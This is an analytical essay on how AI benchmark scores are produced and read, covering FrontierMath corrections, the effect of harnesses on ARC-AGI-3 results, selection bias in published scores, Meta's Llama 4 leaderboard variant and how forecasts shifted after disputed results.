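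A developer can also have a model answer a question many times and submit the most common answer, a method called consensus or majority voting. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition with one attempt and 100% by consensus of eight. Consensus needs no answer key, so a user could do the same at eight times the cost. It only helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer to a question 25% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, it will do worse on that question as the number of votes grows.

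### When 25% held up, and where the test stands now

GPT-5's score appears to be the first independent result on the original test to match OpenAI's claim. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) reported on Epoch's evaluation two days later. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort in Epoch's harness, and Epoch later measured 27% at high effort. Epoch therefore matched the December figure with a public model a little under eight months after OpenAI announced it. ChatGPT Agent's 27% is weaker confirmation because OpenAI ran that test itself.

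When Epoch launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. It had corrected 123 of the main set's original 300 problems and deleted 5, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed about the same.

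Epoch AI's *o3* now puts the released o3 at 33%, more than three times its April 2025 score and above the 25.2% that OpenAI had announced. The new score does not confirm OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI, like Epoch in April, used the faulty test. If about 43% of the problems were impossible to get right and the rest were of ordinary difficulty, Epoch's April score of 10% would become about 17% on a corrected test, and OpenAI's 25% would become about 44%.

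That conversion leaves 16 points of the released model's rise unexplained. The tenfold larger token limit could plausibly explain them, which would fit the view that compute caused most of the original gap. For GPT-5, the same conversion turns 25–29% into 44–51%, close to the 55% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, so the corrections explain most of its rise. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems under the old limit.

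By late 2026 the best score on the corrected Tier 4 was 100%, so it could no longer measure improvement in the best models. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 99%. Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, it launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026, with 68 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that were still open in August. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No sponsor can have the answers in advance, and the same compute limit applies to every developer.

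## Checking the software around the model: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In the FrontierMath dispute, the harness, compute and model version had all changed at once, so nobody could isolate the harness's effect. ARC Prize avoided that problem in September 2026 by running one model, GPT-6 Astra, through ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. It published all twelve scores with their costs.

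### The games and the human baseline

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, which can be a key press, a click on a cell or an undo. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize built 135 games. It published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 semi-private ones to score commercial models, and keeps 55 for its annual competition.

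The human baseline on each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning steps or tool calls, so a model that can run code may simulate a hundred moves and use only one action.

An ordinary player scores well below 100%. Using ARC Prize's logs of human play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because many people get stuck before the last level.

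Very different play can also produce similar scores. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63% (1/1.26² = 0.63). A model that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth would score 67%, because later levels carry more weight.

### What a harness keeps between moves

A language model works out each reply only from what arrives with the request, so it loses anything the harness does not send again. In ARC Prize's standard harness, one move goes like this:

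1. The harness sends the instructions, the record of earlier moves and replies, and the current grid.
2. The model reasons in private, for a length that depends on the effort setting.
3. The model writes a reply that contains its action and any notes it wants to keep.
4. The harness makes the move, adds the reply and the new grid to the record, and discards the private reasoning.

When OpenAI examined it in July 2026, this harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for 42 grids at most. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the record of its opening moves on that level before finishing it.

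The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built into the model developer's service. It keeps the model's private reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read and returns it to the model with the next request. When the conversation grows long, the service's compaction feature condenses it instead of cutting off the beginning.

Without the adapter, a model has to rebuild its reasoning because the record contains its actions but not the reasons for them. Suppose a model clicks on a red bar to find out whether the bar controls a door. The door opens, and the model concludes in its private reasoning that red bars are switches. If its reply contained only the click, on the next turn it receives two grids and the click. It must work out the rule again on every move and may reach a different answer each time.

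### The quarrel over GPT-5.6 Sol

This problem first came to wide notice through an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes the company's own experiment on the 25 public games. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while writing about a sixth as many tokens. With those settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

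Five days earlier, Claude Opus 5 had set the official record of 30.2%. Headlines such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared scores from different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones, on which Sol had done worse. Retained reasoning and compaction multiplied Sol's odds on the public games by about four. The same increase in odds would raise its semi-private score from 7.8% to about 25%, slightly below Opus 5's. Opus 5 may also have had room to improve, because ARC Prize only had time to test it at high effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

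François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He said general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report settings and costs. The Decoder read this as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

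ARC Prize's original policy of testing without a harness had meant the bare loop described above. From September it reported both conditions.

### One model in two harnesses

These are ARC Prize's results for Astra on the 55 semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
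|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less at every effort level. It cost a third less at maximum effort and less than half as much at high effort. o3's higher scores had come from extra computation, but here the more expensive harness scored lower because much of the money was spent repeating reasoning the model had already done. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times as fast.

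The two headline numbers, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the columns is 36 points at maximum, 45 at high and 80 at low, so the size of the harness effect depends on the effort level. The small differences between the adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each setting once.

More reasoning effort raised Astra's score a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. However, in the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

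Astra's notes probably explain part of its lead over Sol in the standard harness. ARC Prize found them more precise and compact than other models' notes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, and used it to carry positions, rules and unfinished plans from one move to the next. The standard score therefore depends on note-taking as well as reasoning, and the score alone cannot show how much of Astra's lead came from each.

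Even the cheaper runs were expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

### The comparison that spread

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, and that on the same harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Other reporters, including Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, avoided the error on the first day by printing both of Astra's scores.

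ARC Prize published no adapter score for Sol, so the two models can't be compared directly in the adapter. The 25% estimate above can substitute for the missing score, because OpenAI's two settings are the ones the adapter uses. On that basis, Astra gained about 75 points over Sol with memory and 55 without it.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. Anyone who charts that column will repeat the mistake, because the harness changed between the July and September scores.

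### Harnesses that outsiders built

Other groups built harnesses that do more than keep a model's reasoning. ARC Prize itself tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built software for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus a script that checked its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize warned that such results reflect the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

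*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes a similar experiment. The harness stored every board in a log file, and Claude Opus 5 searched the log, wrote scripts to test its ideas and saved a plan of moves for the harness to carry out. Opus 5 completed every level and produced 734 scripts. Strands Agents presents the gap between this 99.95% and Opus 5's official score of 30.16% as a measure of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness", and also cites a score of 100% for Opus 5 in a harness from Nvidia.

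That comparison changes the games as well as the harness. The Strands run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, and Opus 5 came out four months after those games did. At launch, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which showed how little a perfect public score proves. The Strands harness did not replay human moves, but its designers could study the games in advance, and the games may have been in the model's training data. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can play such games well with code and a log, but weaker evidence of how well it would play games that were new to both the model and the designers.

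ARC Prize's 2026 competition, in which entrants had to run without internet access on limited hardware, offers a cleaner test of outside harnesses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model, one graphics card and nine hours. The system tested its guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves. It then saved the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, so they remained available when the model's context window filled up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

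Both scores are higher than Astra's 62.7%, although the games were different and the entrants had spent months on this one test. Several small commercial models ARC Prize tested that autumn scored below 6%. A forecaster who saw only those low scores would have badly underestimated what a modest model can do on such games when skilled people build software for it.

### Scores up to November 2026

By November several companies had models scoring close to 100% with the adapter. Faisal names the harness for most of the scores, and the rest can be worked out. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and Faisal puts its standard score at 81.2%, so the 97.72% must come from the adapter.

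| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The two figures might come from different effort levels, but the models rank in the same order with either.

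The two harnesses rank the leading models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 by about two points in the adapter but behind it by 11 in the standard harness. The harnesses also show different amounts of recent progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter score rose by only a tenth of a point because it was already near the maximum, while the standard score rose by 7.6 points.

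A forecaster also cannot convert one kind of score into the other, because the gap varies by model. Fable 5.2 scores about 17 points lower with the standard harness than with the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon 48 points lower.

### Model or system

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare models. Every model gets the same instructions, information and chance to write notes, so no company gains from better software around its model. The standard harness also keeps human ingenuity out of the score. A clever harness can contain most of the solution, and the test is meant to measure how well a model handles something nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize adds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

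OpenAI objects that identical treatment can still favour some models. The company trains its models to keep their private reasoning through a whole conversation, and its products work the same way, so the standard harness tests them in a condition they were not trained for. A model that happens to write fuller replies loses less. The uneven losses in the November scores support this objection, because a harness that held every model back equally would not have reversed the order of the top two.

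OpenAI has another argument, based on the human baseline, that neither side emphasized. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness doesn't let the model do this, and a code interpreter gives the model a tool the human testers lacked. Of the conditions ARC Prize tested, the adapter is closest to the one people played under.

Outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter carries between moves, so they cannot check what the model relied on. Each company also supplies its own adapter, so a difference of a few points may come from the memory software rather than the model. TNW objected that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That goes too far, because the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can turn on, as TNW notes. The objection applies much better to PRO-LONG and the competition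 entries, whose builders designed them around these games.

The standard score shows how models compare with the least possible help, and the adapter score shows what a customer gets from a company's own service, so neither harness is correct for every purpose.

### Which score a forecast needs

A forecast about the pace of progress should use the standard scores, which are the only official series that goes back before September 2026 and still have room to rise. On these scores, the odds rose about 20-fold from GPT-5.5, at 0.4%, to Sol, about 20-fold again from Sol to Astra, and 1.4-fold from Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster who put Astra's adapter score into the same series would see the odds jump by a factor of more than 10,000 and then see progress stop. The odds are only a rough scale, because the scores measure efficiency as well as success, but the distortion is far too large to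 be explained by that.

The adapter score is the right one for forecasting what people will do with these models if they use a service that keeps the model's reasoning, as ChatGPT does. Some firms will connect a model through generic software that works with every provider, and the standard score is a better guide for them because they may drop the reasoning without knowing it. OpenAI says it has found this fault behind a low score on another public benchmark.

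For assessing risk, the relevant figure is the best score anyone could get from the model. Estimating it requires testing the model with a strong outside harness on games the harness's builders have not seen. Strands' 99.95% does not meet the requirement for unseen games, and ARC Prize's official scores do not use a strong outside harness.

Forecasting questions have to name the harness. A question about reaching 85% would have resolved in September with the adapter, but it would still have been open in early December with the standard harness, because the best score with that harness was 81.2%.

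### A step change, but not general intelligence

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in the abilities of leading models. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, at maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. If so, scores on tests like this will tend to stay near zero and then rise very quickly, so a low score is a poor basis for predicting that high scores are far off.

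The change looks smaller on the standard harness, more like a continuation of very fast progress than a break from the trend. In odds, Astra improved on Sol by about as much as Sol improved on GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in between.

ARC Prize also declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he found the result impressive and welcomed the explicit models Astra built of each game, but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

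Astra's other results give some reason for the same caution. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. That was the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 but not at all on the broader index, although it made large gains on some individual tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts.

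ARC Prize has described the gap between AI and people as a moving target since it launched ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the possible criticism that it raises its standard whenever a model meets it. The foundation is already building ARC-AGI-4, which is due in early 2027 and will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and success at 55 short games, in either harness, is evidence about one part of that definition.

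## Checking who chose the published number

ARC Prize published all twelve of its scores for GPT-6 Astra, so readers could see how much they varied. A developer's announcement usually gives one score per test, and the developer may have tried several versions or settings before choosing which score to publish. Publishing the highest of several noisy scores creates an upward bias, called a selection effect, even if every run is conducted honestly and every answer is graded correctly.

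### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants of a model, and each score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will usually have a positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its expected error depends only on k and σ. It is 0.56σ for 2 variants, 1.54σ for 10, 2.0σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50.

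The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, so a reader who has to guess k will not go far wrong. The size of σ matters more. On a test that marks each answer right or wrong, it is the standard error of a proportion,

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of items. For a model that truly solves half the items:

| Items in the test | σ | Expected excess, best of 10 | Expected excess, best of 27 |
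|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.9 points | 14.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |

If a model's true score is 50% and the developer has ten variants, the developer would on average publish about 61% on the small test and 53% on the large one.

These figures are usually too high because the variants answer the same questions. A test that happens to contain many easy questions raises every variant's score, which doesn't help one variant beat another. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. But σ can be larger than the formula suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that standard errors can more than triple on tests whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one text.

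*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores of winning configurations of 11 open-weight models with reference values from simulation and found the scores consistently too high. Adding a margin of error does not remove this bias, because the confidence interval is centred on the inflated score.

The effect on a single leading score can be modest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that one was inflated by 0.9 percentage points, and lowers it to 78.3%. A difference that small hardly changes a rough estimate of how good the best models are, but it matters a great deal when counting records, because many new records beat the old one by less than a point. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025.

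### The edits to Astra's launch post

OpenAI changed the scores in its Astra launch post several times in the first two days. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found changes to five tests. The last column below comes from a copy stored on 5 September, after Forlini's article came out.

| Model and test | First copy, 3 September | Later versions | 5 September |
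|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
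| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch also differed from the published post, giving Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 99.9%. ARC Prize's adapter scores were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from the top setting to the best-scoring one. According to a note under the post's tables, scores are "the maximum at any effort".

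An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. OpenAI had also published the post, withdrawn it and put it back up that afternoon. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the scores.

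Noise could explain the mathematics scores, which are consistent with Fable 5.1 solving 36, 32, 34 and then 36 problems on a 41-problem test. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rates, because Astra's and Sol's fell together and then rose again together. That looks more like a change in the test or the grading.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly and that this helps its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is due to chance. On 200 items, the standard error of a 4.2% rate would be 1.4 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be chance. On 2,000 items, it would be 0.45 points, and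 chance would be a very poor explanation.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. The checkpoint, compute allowance, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But Chen wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

TNW judged that the edits mostly favoured Astra. That is a fair description of launch afternoon, when Astra's hallucination rate halved and its closest rival lost ten points in mathematics, although a higher ExploitBench score for Sol narrowed Astra's lead. But by the version of 5 September, OpenAI had reversed all the large changes, and the remaining edits gave Astra 0.2 points and Anthropic's two models 1.5 and 1.9. The archived copies are therefore weak evidence of deliberate inflation, but better evidence that a score copied on launch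 day may change within the week.

### Llama 4 on the chatbot leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, now called Arena, runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where visitors enter prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its results and its opponents' strength. The ratings can be read like Elo ratings in chess.

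Maverick's score of 1417 put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the ranked version was an experimental one, not the one Meta had released. Meta had tuned the ranked version for conversation, as it acknowledged in small print. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers voters had compared. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

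LMArena then ranked the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place. A fall from 2nd to 32nd is too large to be luck. The experimental version probably was much better at winning votes, but customers could not get it. For that reason, the independent researcher Simon Willison, speaking to The Verge, called the score "completely worthless to me."

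At the time, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on unfinished implementations. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that, according to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the generative AI group.

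LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. Journalists disagree about what Meta has admitted. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of its models to raise its scores, while Forlini wrote that Meta denied it and that LeCun made the admission. Al-Dahle denied that Meta trained on test sets, which does not conflict with LeCun's statement.

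### Private tests of many variants

Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants tested on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 votes there between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants, or 43 counting the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10. Companies could see the scores, release the variant they preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

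"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much a developer can gain by submitting several versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributed the difference between the identical copies' scores to ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise.

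The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best of many variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that these figures depend entirely on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. In its own simulation, the bias was about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

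The formula above supports LMArena when luck is the only effect considered. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, σ is about 6 rating points, so the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if ties count as half a win. The best of 27 would score about 13 points too high, or about 22 with 1,000 votes each, the minimum in Arena's current policy.

The larger estimates make sense if the variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argues that the gain from choosing a better variant should not count as bias, since part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and their measured ratings have a standard error of σ, then on average τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real. With τ = 20 and σ = 6, that is about 92%.

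However, even without noise, the rating measures skill at winning votes on this site. Maverick's long, emoticon-filled answers were good at that, so its rating would have misled a forecaster who took it as a measure of general ability. Private testing also gives developers material to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When they added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

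LMArena's main defence is that selection bias fades as new visitors vote, and it promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the operator pools those votes with the old ones, they reduce the bias but don't remove it. A variant chosen after 3,000 votes would still have 60% of its votes from before the choice once 2,000 more came in, so an 11-point bias would fall to about 7. LMArena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

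Arena's rules are now stricter about the kind of switch Meta made. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a company that launches a model on the site before general release to confirm in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, so outsiders cannot see how many lower scores they left unpublished.

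### Four questions about the choice

If the developer doesn't report how many variants or settings it tried, ten is a reasonable guess, and the reader can subtract up to 1.5σ from the published number. The number of test items then matters more than the number of variants.

It matters who ran each test, because a company has more reason to look for a better setting for its own model than for a rival's. ARC Prize independently measured the ARC-AGI-3 score in the Astra post, but OpenAI itself ran Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

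OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers, according to its *FAQ*. Both facts are reasons to look for an independent re-test, though neither shows that a score is wrong.

One check is whether the developer fixed the selection rule before seeing the scores. Publishing the maximum score at any effort setting is a clear rule, but even when fixed in advance it favors settings that scored well by luck as well as those that perform better. Publishing the first complete run at the highest effort setting avoids this problem. A developer can also avoid it by choosing a variant on one test and reporting its score on another, or by rerunning the winning variant on fresh items and publishing the second score.

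## How much forecasts moved after disputed results

A developer that publishes its luckiest score misleads forecasters only if they rely on it. That reliance is usually hard for outsiders to measure, because few people record one prediction just before a big announcement and another just after. A survey in the winter of 2024–25 came close to collecting both, because it was open when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Epoch AI later measured the released model at about 10% on the same test.

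### The survey that o3 interrupted

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to predict a set of figures for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

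Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and they expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives the starting figures they saw, their median forecasts and the outcomes, as Epoch AI reports them. Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

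| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
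| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. But fewer than two in five respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

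### FrontierMath before and after

The median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was close to the outcome of 40.7%, but it combines two groups that missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 around 30% below the outcome and the median after o3 around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed the early group's median, and a median 30% below 40.7% in relative terms would be about 28%. The early group therefore expected about 11% and the late group about 51%.

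The announcement raised the median by about 40 points and cut its error from 30 points to 10. Epoch AI fairly calls the late group's error a slight over-update, but people who had never heard of o3 were much further off.

OpenAI had also announced a lower score for o3, of 10% or less. Nobody knows what respondents would have forecast if they had seen only that score. A rough estimate can assume that forecasts rise in step with the starting score. When the starting score rose from 2% to 24%, the median forecast rose from 11% to 51%. A starting score of 10% is 36% of the way from 2% to 24% in points, or 62% in log-odds, which would put the median between 26% and 32%. That is 9 to 15 points too low, so the lower score would have produced an error at least about as large as the headline score did, in the other direction.

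The headline number was also closer to correct than the 10% suggests. Epoch AI resolved the FrontierMath question using its own measurements, and by the time it analysed the survey, its highest score for o3 had risen to 18.7%. By that measure, the 24% starting point was about five points too high.

Measured in months, the early group's error was much larger. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini by March 2025, so models reached the early group's year-end forecast about nine months early. The late group's forecast of 51% was close to the 50% that GPT-5.4 Pro scored a few months after the deadline.

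For the other questions, the organisers published their comparison of early and late respondents as charts. They describe the later RE-Bench forecasts as generally more bullish, although o3's announcement included no RE-Bench score.

### A starting score built from guesses

The 24% that late respondents saw carried an asterisk and the word "unconfirmed". Under the survey's rules, a score counted only if the computing cost no more than paying people to do equally well, and OpenAI had not said what the o3 run cost. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, explained the estimate in the comments on a matching question at a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

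Lifland first guessed that o3 had spent $20 a problem to score 8% and $10,000 a problem to score 25%. Lifland estimated that people would need $200 a problem for 8% and $1,000 for 25%. On a logarithmic cost scale, straight lines through the two pairs of estimates cross near 16%, which would be the highest score o3 could reach at human cost. Lifland then decided that a remark by an Epoch AI employee had probably referred to the total cost of the run, not the cost per problem. Lifland lowered the o3 estimates to $7 and $1,200 a problem, which moved the crossing to 24%.

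Eric Neyman, a trader, had guessed 5–10%, the range of OpenAI's lower score. The starting figure could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 24%, depending on guesses about a cost that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Different people before and after

The two groups contain different people, which weakens the comparison. Some late respondents may have taken the survey because o3 had excited them, and they would have been more bullish than the early group anyway. The late group also had up to seven weeks' more news. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents reasoned from old ones.

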